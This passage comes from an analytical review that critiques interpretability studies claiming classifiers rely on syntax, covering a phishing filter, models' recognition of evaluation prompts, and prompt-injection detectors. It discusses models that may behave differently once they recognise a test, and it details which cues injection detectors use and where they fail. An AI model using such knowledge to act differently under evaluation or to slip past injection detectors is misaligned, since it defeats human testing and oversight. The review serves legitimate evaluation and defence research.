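The values also don't indicate the order in which the network runs its heads. Suppose a head in layer 3 identifies the subject and a head in layer 9 uses the result to check the verb. Accuracy is 0.90 with both heads and 0.50 with only one or neither. Each head gets a Shapley value of 0.20, and would get the same value if their layers were swapped. The formula averages over the orders in which the tester switches heads on, which are unrelated to the order in which the network runs them.

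A tester could add the missing information by averaging the layer numbers of the heads, weighted by their positive values, once for a grammatical task and once for a semantic one. If the grammatical average were lower, the heads that matter for grammar would tend to be in earlier layers. That ordering would come from the layer numbers and would show only where the valuable heads are, and a valuable head may compute something that both tasks need.

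In *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong (2025) apply SHAP to BERT's embedding layer, which supplies the initial token vectors, and to its encoder layers. They mask phrases in film reviews with padding tokens, calculate one value for each phrase at the embedding level and another at the encoder level, and add the two. In "Read the book, forget the movie!", the phrase "forget the movie" pushes towards a negative label at the embedding level and a positive one at the encoder level.

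Thogesan and colleagues interpret such changes as sentiment evolving through the network. However, their calculation still uses input phrases as the players and never removes a layer. An embedding layer has no sentiment score of its own, so its values depend on how the tester converts its vectors into a score. Adding the levels is also hard to justify, because if both explain the same final score, the sum counts it twice. The evidence is mainly three example sentences, with no human evaluation and no comparison with explanation methods other than ordinary SHAP. This evidence can't establish that the network processes syntax before meaning.

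### Why early processing need not carry more weight

Even a firm result about layers would leave decision weight open. Suppose a filter works out at layer 3 whether an email's grammar is clumsy (g = 1) or not (g = 0), and at layer 9 whether the email asks for a password (m = 1) or not (m = 0). Both results reach the classifier head, which computes

log-odds of phishing = −2 + 0.2g + 4m

Grammar appears at layer 3 and meaning at layer 9, but a change in grammar moves the log-odds by 0.2, while a change in meaning moves them by 4. If the two coefficients were swapped, probes on those layers would give the same results, but grammar would have twenty times the weight of meaning.

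Real classifiers show a similar gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. Researchers have found syntax most often in BERT, yet the BERT-based classifiers that Pham and colleagues tested kept most of their correct predictions when the words were randomly shuffled.

Early stages can also look more influential than they are, because later stages build on them. If an email filter uses grammar only to work out meaning, disabling the layer that identifies subjects and objects could ruin its predictions, even though rewriting an email in the passive would barely change the score.

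## What attribution studies of working classifiers have found

Developers who want to know why a classifier made a mistake usually start by running an attribution method on real texts, rather than with matched sentences or saved checkpoints. They look for a pattern in the highlighted words and then have to name it. In several recent studies, names like "style", "structure" and "syntax" imply more about grammar than the evidence supports.

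### A phishing filter and formal style

Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained three open language models to label emails "SPAM" or "LEGIT". They used about 33,700 emails from a collection that combines the energy company Enron's archive with added spam, about 6,600 from the SpamAssassin collection, and over 18,600 from a modern phishing collection. The best filter, Gemma 2 9B trained on all three collections, had an F1 score of 0.91 on new emails from the same collections. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A Mistral model scored 0.84 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.66.

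Bobe and colleagues then explained some of Gemma's predictions with Partition SHAP. An analyst manually inferred a rule from the highlighted words in representative emails. In a computer-security newsletter that the dataset labels as spam, "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the prediction strongly towards "LEGIT" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". From cases like this, the researchers conclude that Gemma treats a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy.

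Style can mean vocabulary, layout or sentence structure. The highlighted words suggest that the classifier relied on vocabulary or topic, since "Security" and "Industry News" describe what the newsletter is about. "FREE" and "SPONSOR" might count because of their meaning or their capital letters. None of these words suggests that the classifier used grammar, but a ranking of words could hardly show this even if it did.

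To separate these explanations, a tester could make two versions of the newsletter, one rewritten in short, chatty sentences that keep "Security" and "Industry News", and one that keeps the original sentences but replaces those words. Bobe and colleagues report no such edits, so the formal-style rule is still a hypothesis.

Gemma may have classified the newsletter correctly, since security newsletters and technical discussions, the two kinds of email it most often let through, are often legitimate. Bobe and colleagues also found wrong labels in their data, including an advance-fee scam labelled as legitimate. When they used Gemma to look for more, its confident predictions contradicted 9,834 of 54,743 labels, or 18%. That is hard to reconcile with its 91% accuracy on held-out emails, which implies a mismatch with only 9% of labels. If the labels are unreliable, an analyst can't be sure which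 predictions are errors that need explaining.

The suggested cause is also uncertain. Bobe and colleagues trace the rule to Enron's formal business emails, but the filter they explained was trained on all three collections. They also describe the Enron emails as full of informal material, such as forwarded jokes and chain letters. They had trained another copy of Gemma on Enron alone, so they could have checked the cause by comparing the two copies' SHAP values. If Enron is the source of the rule, the copy trained only on Enron should rely on it at least as much as the other.

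For two scams that Gemma caught despite their wrong labels, the highlighted words were "MONEY" and "Opportunity" in one and "transaction" and "confidence" in the other. These look like lexical cues, although a filter that relied on the messages' meaning would probably weight the same words. The paper first defines positive SHAP values as pushing towards spam, then describes them as pushing towards legitimate, so readers have to work out the direction from the examples.

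The study's only explicit claim about grammar concerns attention heads. Bobe and colleagues compared a legitimate email with versions that each added one suspicious feature, such as a generic greeting or a threat. In one head, attention linked "permanent" to "suspension" and "must" to "You". They conclude that such heads have learned the grammatical structure of phishing tactics and are not keyword detectors.

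"Permanent" modifies "suspension", and "you" is the subject of "must", so the links are at least consistent with grammar. But adding a threat adds new words as well as new constructions, and words that modify each other are usually close together. A fairer comparison would put the same words in a harmless sentence with the same grammar, and then in a different order. The attention patterns also don't show whether the head affects the answer.

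### Recognising a test

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, come closer to naming syntax as a cue, and they followed their attributions with edits. They studied how language models decide whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from real use (deployment). This matters for testing because a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it.

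Six models first labeled prompts and explained their reasoning, then a larger model sorted the explanations into categories. Its choices matched human ones 93% of the time. The table lists the models roughly by size. The last column comes from a later experiment, in which another model rewrote 200 prompts that the models had strongly associated with evaluation. It gives the share of prompts whose label then changed to "deployment".

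| Model | Cited task format | Cited artificial inputs | Cited the prompt's purpose or a known benchmark | Label changed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.5% | 52.5% | 1.5% | 46.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 38.5% | 51.5% | 4.5% | 59.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5% | 58.5% | 4.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 30.5% | 39.0% | 16.0% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 28.0% | 32.0% | 37.0% | 48.0% |

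Singh and Chaudhary call task format and artificial inputs "syntactic triggers", but neither is purely grammatical. Artificial inputs are mainly invented names and placeholder data, such as a city called "Exampleville", which are a matter of vocabulary. They were the more common of the two reasons in five of the six models. Task format includes multiple-choice options as well as formal questions.

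The shift with size is also mostly a change in vocabulary. Between the three smallest models and the three largest, the average share of the models' own explanations that cited artificial inputs fell from 54% to 35%, while the share citing task format fell only from 39% to 31%. Larger models mentioned the purpose of the prompt or a known benchmark much more often, which supports the part of the claim about context. However, Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

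Singh and Chaudhary applied integrated gradients to Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium to get evidence that didn't depend on stated reasons. Using 300 prompts written by another model, they attributed the difference between the scores for the answers "Evaluation" and "Deployment" to individual tokens. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. They take this as a sign that the larger model relies less on isolated format cues and more on the context as a whole.

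Concentration doesn't show what kind of cue a model uses, though. Attributions would be highly concentrated if a model reacted to a single topic word, and diffuse if it reacted to many small layout features. The prompts were also designed to differ in format or in how artificial their inputs were, so they were poorly suited to finding anything else. The attributions were calculated using integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, the version of the method that did worst when Bastings and colleagues planted known cues in BERT's training data.

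Singh and Chaudhary then collected the tokens with the strongest attributions and used a sentence-embedding model to group them by theme. One theme was "sterile interrogative syntax", meaning impersonal, formal questions. This theme describes a group of highlighted tokens. The researchers did not parse the prompts and find that questions scored higher than other sentences.

The published examples make it doubtful that question form is the cue for evaluation. In all four pairs, the deployment version ends in a question and the evaluation version contains a command. In one pair, a developer asks which city to record, while the evaluation version contains an instruction to return the city's name. Only one of the four evaluation prompts contains a question, and it introduces a list of multiple-choice options. If the other prompts are similar, a model could do well by treating commands as a sign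 of evaluation and questions as a sign of deployment, which is the opposite of what the theme's name suggests.

The rewriting experiment was an intervention, but a broad one. The rewriting model had instructions to adapt the format, replace generic names with realistic ones and remove the language of testing, while keeping any code or data intact. On average, 48% of the labels changed. We can't tell how much of that came from the format, the names or the wording, and the grammar changed with them.

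The edits also added meaning. In one example, the rewritten prompt includes a customer-service employee called Alex and a review by a restaurant customer, and the model cites both as evidence of real use. A model that judged only by meaning would also change its answer, because the new text describes a workplace. The result therefore doesn't show that the original answer depended on superficial features.

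The rewriting results also only weakly support an effect of model size. Rewriting changed 54% of the labels on average for the three smallest models and 42.5% for the three largest. But Gemma 3 1B, which nearly always cited format or artificial inputs, changed its answer slightly less often than Phi-3 Medium, which cited them much less often. Singh and Chaudhary also tested adjusting the models' internal values, which changed 27% of labels by itself and 71% when combined with rewriting. The combined figure measures how well the two methods work together, so it provides no further evidence about grammar.

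The models had confidently labelled all 200 prompts as evaluations, so almost any rewrite might have changed some of the labels. A useful baseline would have been a rewrite that changed as many words but kept the prompt recognisable as a test.

### Imperatives and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attempt to give a language model instructions its operator has not authorised, often by placing them in text the model is supposed to treat as data. Detectors are meant to flag such text before the model acts on it. Since instructions are often imperative sentences, grammar might seem to be a good guide for detecting them.

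In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) compared a grammar-based detector of injected instructions with two trained ones, for use in a system that summarises citizens' opinions on policy questions. He tested them on genuine opinions from a UK experiment and on injected instructions he wrote himself. The grammar-based detector uses the spaCy parser to find imperatives, for example by looking for a main verb without a subject or a verb after "please", and flags any text with more than one imperative.

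The trained detectors were Qwen3Guard, which recognises several categories of unsafe content, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which applies a written policy. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard flagged 99.3% of the injected texts and none of the genuine opinions. Gudiño-Rosero reports that it did substantially better than both alternatives.

An imperative is a poor sign of an attack in political writing. "Protect our pensions and build more homes" contains two imperatives, so it would trigger the grammatical detector, but it is an ordinary opinion addressed to the government. To tell it from an attack, a detector has to identify whom the writer is addressing and what the writer wants them to do. The policy given to GPT-OSS-SafeGuard makes this distinction by allowing imperative language that doesn't ask the model to alter the summary.

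The comparison is still not a clean test of syntax against meaning, partly because some of the parser's rules are crude. One flags commands that have a subject but no word like "should" or "must", as in "You stop that". English statements can have the same form, as in "You pay more tax every year", so the rule could cause false alarms that a better grammatical detector would avoid. The method also cannot learn from examples which imperatives matter.

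GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had the advantage of a policy written for this task, while Qwen3Guard had only its general category for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The injected texts came from 40 templates with different topics filled in, so the 99.3% is based on far fewer independent examples than there were texts. Gudiño-Rosero didn't run an attribution method or edit the grammar of individual texts, so we don't know whether GPT-OSS-SafeGuard gives any weight to imperatives.

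A tester could use genuine opinions to check whether the detector reacts to imperative grammar. Rewriting "The government should protect our pensions" as "Protect our pensions" changes the grammar but keeps the view. If the rewritten versions cause more false alarms across many such pairs, the detector is reacting to the imperative. If they don't, it can evidently distinguish a citizen's demand from an instruction to the model.

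### Structural signals that are not grammar

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) add "structural signals" to several detectors. "Structural" here refers to the order of authority among the people and systems that supply text to a model. Their rules match phrases that claim authority, such as those presenting a message as coming from the system's operator. Each match adds points to a score, and some signs of a harmless context, such as a discussion of security research, subtract points. The rules don't parse sentences, so most of them are lexical cues in this report's terms.

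Akinrele and Gowda trained their detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on three collections from other sources. The collection most informative about false alarms combines attacks with harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore" and "system". Each cell of the table first gives the macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to harmful and harmless prompts. It then gives the share of harmful prompts the detector catches when it wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless ones. All figures are averages over three training sets.

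| Detector | General harmful prompts | Attacks and harmless lookalikes | Standard injection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 0.50 / 11% | 0.81 / 23% | 0.67 / 4% |
| The same, with flags for suspicious phrases | 0.56 / 11% | 0.62 / 1% | 0.59 / 1% |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.72 / 19% | 0.61 / 1% | 0.72 / 6% |
| The same, with authority rules | 0.73 / 19% | 0.65 / 1% | 0.73 / 6% |
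| RoBERTa | 0.75 / 44% | 0.64 / 11% | 0.64 / 10% |
| The same, with authority rules | 0.75 / 46% | 0.61 / 28% | 0.64 / 12% |

For sentence embeddings, adding the authority rules raised macro-F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 but did not change the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. For RoBERTa, the rules made little difference in two of the three tests. In the third, which used the harmless lookalikes, they raised the share caught from 11% to 28%, but the result for RoBERTa alone had a standard deviation of 11 points across the three training sets. At a 10% false-alarm rate, adding the rules lowered the share caught from 57% to 53%.

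The second row shows the risk of lexical cues more clearly. Adding flags for suspicious phrases helped slightly with general harmful prompts, but on the harmless lookalikes it cut the share of attacks caught from 23% to 1%. Harmless prompts containing the flagged phrases probably scored so high that the detector could no longer separate them from attacks. LLM Guard, a ready-made detector that Akinrele and Gowda tested for comparison, caught none of the attacks in this collection at the same false-alarm rate.

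The failures on the lookalikes show that some detectors overreact to certain words, but not that a better detector would need grammar. Simple counts of words and word pairs had the best macro-F1 on that collection, 0.81, with almost no information about sentence structure. The attacks and the harmless prompts came from different datasets, so they may differ in topic or typical vocabulary as well as in intent.

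RoBERTa also did much worse on all three collections than on new prompts from its training sources, where its macro-F1 was 0.95, so at least some of the cues it had learned were specific to those sources. An attribution computed only on prompts from those sources could describe such cues accurately but not show how the detector works on other prompts.

### Comparing the cues

For each study, the table lists the researchers' name for the cue and the kind of property the evidence points to. The last column covers only edits or comparisons the researchers made.

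| Study | Name of the cue | Most likely kind of cue | What the test changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobe and colleagues, newsletter | Formal style | Vocabulary or topic | Nothing |
| Bobe and colleagues, attention heads | Grammatical structure of a threat | Vocabulary, position or grammar | Added a whole threat, but measured only attention |
| Singh and Chaudhary | Format and interrogative syntax | Layout, artificial names and sentence type | Format, names and meaning together |
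| Gudiño-Rosero | Imperatives | Grammar, by design | Compared whole detectors |
| Akinrele and Gowda | Structural signals | Phrases that claim authority | Added or removed groups of features |

The only clearly grammatical cue in the table is the one Gudiño-Rosero built into a detector by hand. In the trained classifiers, most of the cues that researchers call style, format or structure could be specific words or layout features, partly because the researchers start from a list of tokens. Someone who sees "which", "following" and "select" near the top may reasonably think of exam questions, whether or not the classifier's output depends on those words forming a question.

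The names can also make different findings seem to agree. Singh and Chaudhary use "structural" to mean layout, while Akinrele and Gowda use it to mean claims to authority. A review that counted both as evidence of reliance on syntax would combine results about different properties, neither of which is sentence structure.

### The missing control for vocabulary

No published study seems to state the syntax-first claim, test it with SHAP, and include a control that separates grammar from vocabulary. One may exist under another name, since researchers use the word "syntax" loosely. The closest results come from experiments without SHAP, such as the study of syntactic templates, or from Shapley methods that treat word order as a separate feature.

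The control would start with pairs of texts that contain the same words and convey the same message in different constructions. Moving a clause is one way to make them:

A: "Unless you reply, your account will close"

B: "Your account will close, unless you reply"

Suppose a phishing filter that ignores capital letters scores A at 0.80 and B at 0.65. If the tester replaces hidden words with mask tokens, the two texts are identical once everything is masked, so they have the same base value. The base values then cancel, and the difference between the scores equals the sum of the differences between the words' SHAP values:

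s(A) − s(B) = Σ [φ_i(A) − φ_i(B)]

With a base value of 0.10, the SHAP values sum to 0.70 in A and 0.55 in B. "Unless" might have a value of 0.25 in A and 0.12 in B, while the other words sum to 0.45 in A and 0.43 in B. "Unless" would then account for 0.13 of the 0.15 difference, which suggests that the filter responds to a condition at the start of a sentence. The tester could try "if" and "until" next to see whether the effect comes from the construction or only from the word "unless".

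Running the filter twice is enough to measure the 0.15. The tester can also use SHAP to get an idea of which words the construction affects, but only by running it on both versions.

The other half of the control keeps the construction and changes the words. "Unless you respond, your profile will shut" has nearly the same message as A, so a lower score would suggest that the filter relies on particular words. "Unless it rains, our match will start" keeps only the construction. If it scores 0.20, replacing both the words and the message lowers the score by 0.60, four times the effect of moving the clause. As with the other tests, the tester would need many such texts and several trained copies of the filter.

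For the study of evaluation prompts, a useful comparison would present the same task as a question and as a command, each with and without multiple-choice options. If adding the options changes the label for both sentence types, the cue is layout. To test questions separately from question words, a tester could compare "The payment has failed" with "Has the payment failed", which use the same words in a different order, and leave out the punctuation. Part of any difference could still come from meaning, because asking whether something happened doesn't mean the same as stating that it did.

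Negation is a poor edit for testing whether a model weights syntax ahead of meaning, because adding "not" changes the vocabulary, grammar and message together. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) examines how language models' ethical decisions respond to changes in polarity (whether a statement is positive or negative) and reports substantial inconsistency that varies by scenario. Asking the models to reason first often reduced the inconsistency, which would fit a reaction to surface triggers, but sometimes increased it. Such an experiment can show that a model handles negation badly, but not whether the word "not" or the construction around it is responsible.

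A filter can also learn to rely on a word such as "unless" instead of the conditional construction it usually appears in. A tester who can retrain the filter should therefore include harmless emails that contain "unless" and phishing emails that express conditions in other ways in the training data. A tester who can't retrain it should report results separately for any combinations of words and constructions that never appeared in its training data.
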